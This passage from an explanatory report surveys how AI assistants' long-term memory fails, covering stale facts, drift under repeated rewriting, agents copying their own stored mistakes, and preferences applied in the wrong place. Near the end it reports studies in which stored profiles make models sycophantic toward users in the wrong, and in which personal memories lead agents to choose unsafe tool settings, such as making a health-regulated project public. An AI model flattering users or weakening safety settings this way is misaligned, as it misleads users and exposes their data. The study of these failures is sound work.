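| The update was never stored | The store has no entry about Portland |
| The update was stored but not retrieved | The store has the entry, but the text sent to the model does not include it |
| The update was retrieved but not used | The model received the Portland entry and still answered for Seattle |

To tell these failures apart, a developer needs access to the store and a log of exactly what reached the model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes a way to measure each failure by asking many questions three times each: normally, then with the right stored entry supplied, then with the original message supplied. In an invented example where accuracy is 50%, 70% and 90% respectively, search failures account for 20 points of lost accuracy, errors in writing the entries account for another 20, and the model's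 mistakes when given the original message account for the last 10.

Studies differ on which failure is most common. *EvalMem* (2026) examined seven memory systems on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini, and traced each wrong answer to one or more causes. Retrieval problems affected 22.1% of all questions, storage problems 7.7%, and problems using the evidence 6.5%. *MemConflict* (2026) also found that retrieval caused most errors in most systems. But *WhenLoss* (2026) found that most of the systems it tested would gain more from improving how they write memories than how they search them.

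Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, attribute errors almost entirely to failures to use evidence rather than failures to retrieve it. In a sample of 300 questions, 73.3% were answered wrongly even though the evidence could be retrieved, and only 7.0% had evidence that could not be retrieved. However, they tested this with a separate, simple vector search that only had to find the right conversation, so an error could count as a failure to use evidence even if the memory system's own search had missed the crucial sentence. *EvalMem* examined what each system's own search returned, and counted evidence that ranked low or was buried in irrelevant text as a retrieval problem. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a retrieval failure.

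*DyadMem* (2026) suggests that many errors occur while models build and search their memory, before they read the memories to answer a question. The 20 models tested answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly when given the right memories. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, average accuracy was 47.7% for open-weight models and 57.4% for proprietary ones.

Facts that have changed are harder for an assistant to recall correctly than facts in general, because the old version is usually still in the store and matches the question just as well as the new one. When *EvalMem* used simulated users whose circumstances changed as they talked, average accuracy fell from 68.1% to 60.8%. Accuracy was lowest, at 47.3%, on questions about changes that the user later reversed.

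### STALE: changes that nobody announces

People seldom tell an assistant that an earlier statement is no longer true. *STALE*, a benchmark released in May 2026 by Chao, Bai and colleagues, tests whether models notice anyway. In each of its 400 scenarios, an old message supports a belief about the user and a later message makes that belief false. The change is never stated explicitly, so the model has to infer it from common knowledge.

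Half the scenarios involve a single attribute, such as where a user lives. She says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. A user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later he says he has broken his leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but he won't be riding to work for a while.

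Language models wrote the scenarios, and at least one member of the research team reviewed each one. The team then turned both messages into short conversations and placed them among unrelated ones. A full history has 50 conversations and averages about 152,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. In the cycling example, they would be:

- **Direct:** whether the user still commutes by bike.
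- **Presupposing the old fact:** a request for a new scenic route, since the user enjoys the daily ride to work.
- **Ordinary request:** how best to get to the office for a meeting tomorrow.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure is for conflicts within one attribute and the second is for conflicts between two attributes.

| System | Direct | Presupposing the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
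|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
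| Zep with GPT-4o-mini | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among existing models, behind only CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype. On conflicts within one attribute, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. An operator who checks a memory by asking "Do I still live in Seattle?" could therefore get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the assistant will stop recommending places there. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) similarly found that models described conflicts in a user's memories more reliably than they acted on them.

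Models sometimes handle false premises better than this. Long and colleagues also asked questions that contradicted what the user had said, and the three models that read the whole history corrected the false premise in between 79.0% and 88.6% of them. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the premises in STALE had once been true. A model that looks for evidence of such a premise will find it in the user's own words.

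Four of the five existing memory frameworks scored under 10%, and only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o-mini without a framework. The comparison is a little unfair to the frameworks, which had to find the two important conversations themselves. The full history was too long for GPT-4o-mini alone, so Chao and colleagues gave it a shortened version that always included both. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, so the low scores don't show how the same frameworks would perform with a stronger one.

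Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. In eight of its ten errors, it marked a correct answer wrong, so the scores may be slightly too low.

Two objections to the test are stronger. First, a question can itself be new evidence, since someone who asks for a cycling route may have recovered. But the grader accepted any answer that acknowledged the later message, so "If your leg has healed, try the river path" should have passed. Second, every scenario contains a conflict. A system that doubted every old entry would therefore do well on direct questions, but in daily use it would annoy a user who still lived in Seattle.

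Some of the conflicts between attributes are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. But the user could be on holiday, so an assistant that changed a home address on this evidence would sometimes replace a true entry with a false one.

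### How LightMem kept both versions

LightMem performed best among the existing frameworks, so Chao and colleagues examined where it failed. For direct questions, its search returned the new evidence among the top 20 entries in 77.5% of cases, yet 56.1% of the answers in those cases were wrong. When the question presupposed the old fact, the search found the new evidence equally often, but 99.0% of the answers were wrong.

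When LightMem stored the new evidence, it looked up the three most similar existing entries, and in 60.5% of cases these included the old one. But it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating, or roughly 2% of all cases. Both versions then remained in the store, and the old one ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions.

In one scenario, a user based in Seattle later moved to Austin and set up local services there. The assistant said the user had moved to Austin when asked directly, but still supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The search for that request ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, so the assistant failed to use information it had retrieved. For the ordinary request, the search failed to retrieve the move from the same store, with no Austin entry in the top 20.

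A developer who checked the log of the Seattle request would see that the Austin entry reached the model, and might conclude that the model was at fault. A better model might have avoided the error, but LightMem could also have prevented it months earlier by retiring the Seattle entry, so the best place to fix a failure is not always where it becomes visible.

### What one obsolete sentence does

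In LightMem's results, the old entry was only one of many things that could have confused the model. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated its effect in October 2026. They took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a test in which numbered statements contradict earlier ones and the higher number always wins. For each question, they gave the model four statements in two versions:

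1. the latest statement about the fact and three unrelated statements
2. the latest statement, the obsolete statement and two of the same unrelated statements.

The prompt was the same each time and included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly with the first version and 33 (44.6%) with the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 answers that went from right to wrong across the two models gave the obsolete value.

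The result may partly reflect the benchmark's design, because its new facts are invented while its old ones often match the real world. For example, an early statement correctly gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one changes this to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore don't claim that age alone causes the effect. The drop could be smaller for personal facts, such as where a private user lives, because a model doesn't already know them from training.

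Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise another doubt about the benchmark in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*. They found 67 questions in its conflict section whose official answers are based on overwritten statements. This matters less here because both models scored 100% when they were given only the latest statement, so the official answers to these 74 questions must agree with it.

When Poikarayil and colleagues used keyword search on all 100 questions in the set, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% with about four retrieved statements to 32% with about 34, although the latest statement was present every time. In a longer history, it fell from 69% to 58%. Developers who retrieve more entries to fix missed updates may therefore make the answers worse.

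*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses real facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of 468 questions. Murshed then compared two stores, one with old versions removed and one with them kept. Both returned the same first result for each question, which was the current fact in 98.9% of cases, so they differed only in the other four results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the cleaned store and 32.7% with the store that kept old versions. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%.

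The entries in that comparison had no dates, so the model had no sound way to choose between two teams. When Murshed added the year to each entry, the gap disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. Adding the year raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 65.6 points with the store that kept old versions. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that when tool-using agents retrieve an old and a new value without dates or sources, they sometimes average them, ask the user or pick the old one.

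But a wrong date can do more harm than no date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and a stored note that put it in Room A. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. When the note appeared newer than the calendar entry, it followed the note in 94% to 100% of cases at the two strongest settings. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so in 43% and 63% of cases. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them.

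Merged records should keep the dates of their sources. If a background process stamps a two-year-old address with today's date, the old address will appear newer than last month's correction, and the model may reasonably use it instead.

### State drift

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues gave the name "state drift" to failures in which the relevant fact is in the model's context but the model acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. State drift can happen without any change to the store, unlike memory drift, in which the stored content itself becomes less accurate.

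Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval that supplies all the necessary conversations, to rule out retrieval failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and they classified 16 of those failures (44.4%) as state drift. That was the largest category of failure, but only about 5% of all questions. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of longer tasks, drift accounted for 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning.

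These rates depend heavily on who does the classifying. On LongMemEval, a DeepSeek model labelled 23 of the 36 failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20, and Fan and colleagues counted only the 16 on which both agreed. The two models gave the same verdict on 25 of the 36 failures, or 69.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

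*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Given how often each model chose drift, the models would have agreed by chance about 51.6% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.694 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.37, which is modest. Two runs of the DeepSeek judge agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.67, but a model's agreement with itself doesn't show that its judgments are right.

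Two human annotators reviewed 12 failures, half of which the model judges had disputed. The judge had labelled six of the 12 as drift, while the annotators labelled only one and three. Twelve cases are too few to correct the main figures, but Fan and colleagues accept that their rates are upper limits.

The drift category also includes errors that don't involve outdated entries. In one example, a user had mentioned a 5-gallon fish tank, a 20-gallon tank that came up repeatedly, and a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child, mentioned only once. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the model said two. It missed a tank, but none of the facts were out of date. Drift made up 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combined several conversations, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about updated facts. The 44.4% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often models use an old fact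 instead of a new one.

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, StateMemBench, to measure that more directly. It states every change openly and includes the outdated or otherwise tempting value among the possible answers. Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of 322 questions correctly and gave the tempting value for 64.0%. GPT-5.4 Nano scored highest of the models that read the full history, at 27.7%. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected scenarios that defeat simple habits, such as trusting the most recent or most frequent mention. Unlike STALE, StateMemBench also includes scenarios in which the old value still holds. Most systems did very well on those, so their usual error was to keep a value too long.

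### From benchmarks to products

A benchmark score is not the rate at which an assistant gives outdated answers in daily use. That rate also depends on how often people ask about something that has changed:

*rate of outdated answers = share of requests that depend on a changed fact × failure rate on those requests*

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 37% of the ordinary requests in STALE. If 2% of a user's real requests depended on an unannounced change, and the model failed equally often on those, about 0.7% of its answers would be outdated, or one in 135. The 2% is a guess, and the real share would be much higher in the weeks after a move.

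The failure rate could be higher or lower in practice. STALE gives the model a single conversation that reveals the change, and Chao and colleagues removed any later one that might have confirmed it. A real user who had moved to Portland would probably go on to mention its weather, shops and buses. But real circumstances can also change gradually or several times, which STALE doesn't cover. None of these tests covers a change the user never mentions.

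Tests of released software show that a product's settings can matter as much as its design. Murshed ran Zep's Graphiti library on 150 facts. The library correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks and ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3%, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

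Murshed also tested two releases of Mem0's open-source library. The same model answered 72.0% of questions correctly with the older release, which could update and delete entries, and 62.7% with the newer one, which does neither. Neither release returned a date showing when a fact was valid, so a developer couldn't add dates to the prompt from the search results. The hosted version of Mem0 has time-related features that this test didn't cover.

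Complete assistants can also fail because of what they store. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed conversations to the personal agent Hermes and then inspected its files. After a user revised something, Hermes still held the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases, depending on the setup.

Much less evidence is available for the large consumer assistants. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's own score of 75.1% for keeping ChatGPT's memory current. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited the memory of commercial assistants for privacy risks rather than outdated entries. It notes that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all have memory on by default, so many people may receive answers based on old entries without having chosen to use the feature.

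The models in these tests are also older than those in current products. The newest ones in STALE date from early 2026, and Qwen2.5-7B, which was most affected by the obsolete sentence, dates from 2024. Qwen3-14B was affected much less, so newer and larger models may well do better still. But the coding agents that Xu and Wu tested ran on more recent models and still mostly followed an outdated instruction file, even though Claude Code usually pointed out the conflict. A coding agent has reasons to obey an instruction file that don't apply to a note about someone's address, but the result suggests that a model that can spot an outdated entry may still act on it.

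## Detecting drift in stored content and in behaviour

Memory drift is a gradual departure of stored content from the truth. It can happen when a model changes the user's meaning while summarising, which leaves statements that were never true, unlike an outdated entry, which was true when the assistant saved it. Behavioural drift is a change in what the assistant does that its entries cause and nobody asked for. It can happen even when every entry is correct, if the assistant applies one where it doesn't belong. Comparing entries with what the user said can reveal memory drift, but behavioural drift shows only in the assistant's answers and actions.

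### How a preference hardens

In an invented example, a user writes, "For short trips I sometimes prefer the train." The assistant saves this, and a background process rewrites the memory every few weeks, each time starting from the previous version:

| Version | Stored text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | Sometimes prefers trains for short trips | Nothing important |
| First rewrite | Prefers trains for short trips | "Sometimes" has gone |
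| Second rewrite | Prefers trains to flying | "For short trips" has gone, and flying has appeared |
| Third rewrite | Avoids flying | A preference has become a habit |
| Fourth rewrite | Refuses to fly | A habit has become a rule |

Each version is a fairly plausible summary of the one before, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring versions might approve all four rewrites. Comparing the last version with the user's message would show the problem. Otherwise, the user might discover it when she asks how to get from London to Tokyo and receives a two-week itinerary of trains and ferries.

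Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give a similar illustration, in which a taste for mildly spicy food turns into a love of very spicy food and the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a real example in an entry written by a model. In a public set of test conversations, a character named Sharon Brown hopes to start a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. In the stored entry, she was actively building the academy with the network's support.

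Liu and Zhao checked whether 400 entries from two sets of test conversations were supported by the conversation history. When they compared each entry only with the passages cited by the model that wrote it, 42.5% of the entries in one set and 51.0% in the other lacked enough support. About 60% of those had enough support once the researchers added other passages from earlier in the history, which left between 17% and 21% of all entries unsupported. An operator who checks only the cited passages will therefore raise many false alarms. Models made most of the judgments, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

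Liu and Zhao also followed entries through repeated rewriting. They counted how often the memory changed the time of an event, and how often it changed an event's status, for example from planned to completed:

| Model | Wrong time, at first writing | Wrong time, by round 4 | Wrong status, at first writing | Wrong status, by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
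| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The increase is large, but rewriting may not explain all of it, because the set of entries, the model's settings and the number of cited passages also varied between rounds. Liu and Zhao therefore describe the trend without claiming a cause.

An operator comparing successive versions of a drifting memory would see qualifiers such as "sometimes", "might" and "for short trips" disappear. Later versions would state plans as facts, and their entries would be shorter and more absolute. The operator cannot see these changes if the application keeps only the latest version.

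### Putting a number on drift

Reading every version takes time, so a developer may want a score. Lam and colleagues define one:

*drift = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))*

*M* is the current memory and *K* is a reference record of the truth. *E* turns each text into an embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity that vector stores use. Drift is therefore 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Nobody has a perfect record of the truth, so Lam and colleagues suggest that *K* be a log of the original observations that the application can add to but never change.

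The drift score has the same weaknesses as the embeddings it is based on. "The user is allergic to peanuts" and "The user is not allergic to peanuts" are about the same subject and differ by one word, so their embeddings may well be close together. The score would then be small, although the change could put the user in hospital. A harmless rewording such as "She can't eat groundnuts" could easily score higher.

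A single error in a large memory also barely changes the score. Suppose a memory has 100 entries on unrelated subjects, each with an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the embedding of the whole memory is their sum. If a rewrite replaces one entry with something unrelated to any of them, the old and new versions share 99 of their 100 parts, so their similarity is 0.99 and the drift is only 0.01. Real embedding models don't just add sentences together, but the example shows why a developer should compare each entry with its own source instead of scoring the whole memory at once.

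The reference log is also an imperfect check on memory, because it records what the user said, which may no longer be true. If she moves house and never mentions it, the memory and the log agree but both are out of date. If she mentions it, the log contains both addresses, so a correct memory with only the new one differs from the log. A drift score is therefore more useful for choosing which entries a person should read than for deciding which are wrong.

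Lam and colleagues also argue that if each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, drift after *T* rewrites is at most *T* × *ε*. If the application corrects the memory against the log every *N* rewrites, the error stays below about *N* × *ε*, plus whatever the correction misses. With an *ε* of 0.01, 100 rewrites could add an error of up to 1.0, while correcting after every 10 would limit it to about 0.1.

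This limit follows from assumptions, and Lam and colleagues report no measurements. The true error could be much smaller, since some changes may cancel out. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their goals in rewriting tasks and simulated conversations, and found that the drift levelled off. However, that study concerned drift within a conversation, and levelling off is reassuring only if it happens early. In Liu and Zhao's data, Qwen's error rates were above 90% by the fourth round and could hardly have risen further.

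### What repeated rewriting does to performance

Most experiments on rewriting use agents that store lessons about how to do a task, because success at a task is easy to score. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined a method in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step, using DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps. At step 60 the notes came to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

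The researchers call this context collapse. It is only one case, but the notes lost 99% of their length in one step, so an operator could catch it with a simple alarm. Their method avoids it by having the model propose small, separate additions, which ordinary code then merges into the notes.

Slower damage is harder to notice. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. They came from a version of ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 then built a memory from correct solutions to the same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory, but when it updated the memory after each puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Since the solutions were correct,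 the damage came from the way the model updated its memory.

The team then ran a larger version ten times, with 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved inflates the no-memory figure, but it can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

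To find out which part of an update does the harm, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do. Each version of the test supplied the same material in the same order:

| What the model could do in each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
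| Nothing, because the agent used the original records | 76.6% |

Scores rose by 20.8 points when the model could still delete entries but no longer rewrite them. Hiding earlier entries from a model that could only add new ones raised scores by 20.0 points, presumably because old mistakes no longer influenced new entries. The researchers single out rewriting as the most damaging step, but on these figures showing the model its earlier entries looks about equally harmful. Even the best restricted version did worse than the original records, so the model must have lost some information when it first summarised them.

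Stronger models don't escape the problem. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own memory in a coding agent called OpenCode:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, so a fall from the peak isn't always a reason to switch memory off. The team also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and the one from *Agentic Context Engineering*, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting.

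One cause is that the models kept a lesson but dropped the conditions under which it applied, much like the loss of "for short trips" in the train example. In a benchmark of simulated household tasks, lessons from one kind of task misled the agent on a similar kind that differed in whether it had to clean an object before putting it somewhere.

A single stored entry can noticeably worsen an agent's performance. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything. Removing that entry raised the agent's success rate.

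An operator could detect this kind of decline by running a fixed set of tasks at intervals, both with memory on and with it off. If the score with memory rises and then falls while the score without it stays level, the memory is the likely cause. Without the memory-off score, an operator could mistake a change in the underlying model for memory drift.

These agents stored lessons, which are harder to summarise than a fact such as a home city, so a user profile might degrade more slowly. Rewriting can also sometimes help. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that rewrote its text memory ended with 76% recall, compared with 14% for one that didn't. When the researchers deliberately corrupted details in 37% of the turns that contained an answer, recall was still 60%. But 14% is a weak baseline. Plain search over the original chats did much better in tests by He and colleagues, though on different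 benchmarks.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose tastes in food changed over 20 tasks. In one setup, the model kept updating a summary of her preferences. It crossed out spicy food and pork, added Cantonese food and durian, and kept her limits on restaurant ratings and delivery time. In the other, a search over separate records often failed to return preferences that were stored. The summary scored 0.18 higher than the search on the benchmark's measure of success. This case study covers one user, but her changing preferences are closer than puzzle solutions to what a consumer assistant stores.

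### Copying earlier mistakes

An agent can also accumulate errors without rewriting anything, if it saves its own work and later uses it as an example. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one classifies attacks on computer networks. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and what it had done in each.

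Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding to the memory. These are the success rates:

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
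| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for the first two agents, and made almost no difference to the third. The last rule used the benchmark's own answers in place of a careful human reviewer, so a real reviewer would probably help less. Using a model's judgment instead nearly doubled the success rate on health records but lowered it on driving.

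Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, even if the old output was wrong. To check that errors were responsible, they reran the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past outputs with the correct answers. Performance improved immediately. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it worked, because the agent copied its earlier mistakes and saved the results.

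When an agent reuses its own stored mistakes, an operator sees its error rate rise as the store grows and the same mistake turn up in many answers. A log of what the agent retrieved would let the operator trace a wrong answer back to an earlier one.

Deleting a false entry may not remove the error. Suppose the false entry "Refuses to fly" has led the assistant to book five train journeys. The user deletes the entry, but the next time the background process reads her history, it finds the five train journeys and writes "Always travels by train". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

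Wang and colleagues compared agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that stored the guidance for later. On ALFWorld, a household benchmark, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of new tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding was also better in a simulated shop, by 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These results are good evidence that storing the guidance did harm. The evidence that old errors reappeared in new entries is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found associations but did not establish a cause. Both kinds of agent also kept records of their past work, so an error could still have spread through those records.

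### An accurate preference in the wrong place

An entry can be true, current and faithful to the user's words, and still cause a mistake. Suppose a memory records that a user skims novels because slow chapters bore him. At work, he asks the assistant to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The merging tool can check the data in "quick" or "comprehensive" mode, and the assistant chooses "quick" because of the memory, even though how he reads novels has no bearing on how carefully the catalogue needs checking.

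The example is adapted from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* by Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They wrote 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The traits were impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk and self-reliance. In each scenario, the model had to call a tool with some settings that mattered for safety, security, performance or legal compliance.

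Each model handled every scenario under three conditions: with no personal memories, with five or six neutral ones, and with five or six that reflected the trait. All the memories were about private life. The researchers repeated each test five times and scored the neutral and biased conditions as

*degradation rate = critical settings that changed for the worse / all critical settings*

where a change means a difference from the model's choice with no personal memories. If a tool has four critical settings and the memories worsen two of them, the rate is 0.5.

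Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.50 with biased memories and 0.07 with neutral ones. The other models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Llama 3.3 70B.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Dabas and colleagues designed the test to provoke the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. Some memories also used words that appeared in the tool's settings, such as "quick".

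To see how much this tailoring mattered, the researchers gave each scenario a set of memories written for another scenario with the same trait. The difference between the biased and neutral rates fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. Tailoring therefore accounted for about 15% of the effect in Gemini and 59% in GPT-5.4.

The problem persisted when the models got their memories through Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem instead of directly. These systems often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so a remark about novels could be saved as a general preference for speed. An entry that reads only "Prefers quick results" doesn't show that the user was talking about books, so this drift in the stored memory also causes drift in the model's behaviour.

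An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B suggests that models may apply preferences so broadly because they treat a description of the user partly as an instruction. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity changed when they explicitly told it to act on a trait, such as valuing speed. Biased memories shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers shifted it back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases it had previously got wrong.

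Real tools have settings like these. Dabas and colleagues used a model to scan 6,062 tools in a public registry, and it flagged 608 as vulnerable. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, they provoked drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those samples are typical, about one in seven tools in the registry is vulnerable to memories written to cause drift. In one test, a tool for creating software projects would have made a project public instead of private, even though the project's code was subject to American health privacy law.

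An operator would find nothing unusual in the error logs, because "quick" is a value the tool accepts. The user would probably see only a message that the merge had succeeded. The clearest sign would be that the assistant chooses a different setting when it handles the same request without its memory. A single difference would be weak evidence, because even neutral memories changed 5% to 12% of the critical settings for the worse. The operator would therefore need to repeat the comparison several times.

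### Profiles that make an assistant too agreeable

Stored memory can affect advice as well as actions. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing about a user increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then had models write a memory profile of each student from the conversations.

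Next, the researchers asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten cases. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample.

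The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no information about the user, and how many percentage points the researchers estimate each kind of information added:

| Model | No information | With a memory profile | With the full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
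| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user. The study couldn't test consumer products directly, and these may use gentler instructions or better profiles.

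Part of the effect does not depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained no personal details, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who compares answers with and without a memory should therefore add a third condition, with neutral text of the same length as the memory.

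The students also rated explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Access to a student's conversations made the explanations closer to that student's views only when the model could infer those views, and the increase was a modest quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

*DRIFTLENS* (2026) measured how stored details about a user's persona change the reasoning that models write out before giving open-ended guidance. The details shifted this reasoning by a Cohen's *d* of about 0.35 to 0.98, depending on the model. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These figures measure how much the reasoning changed, not whether it got worse.

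Operators may find sycophancy harder to notice than a wrong tool setting. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so user ratings could go up as the advice gets worse. The operator would have to ask the same question with and without the stored profile and check whether criticism disappears when the profile is loaded.

### When a change is what the user wanted

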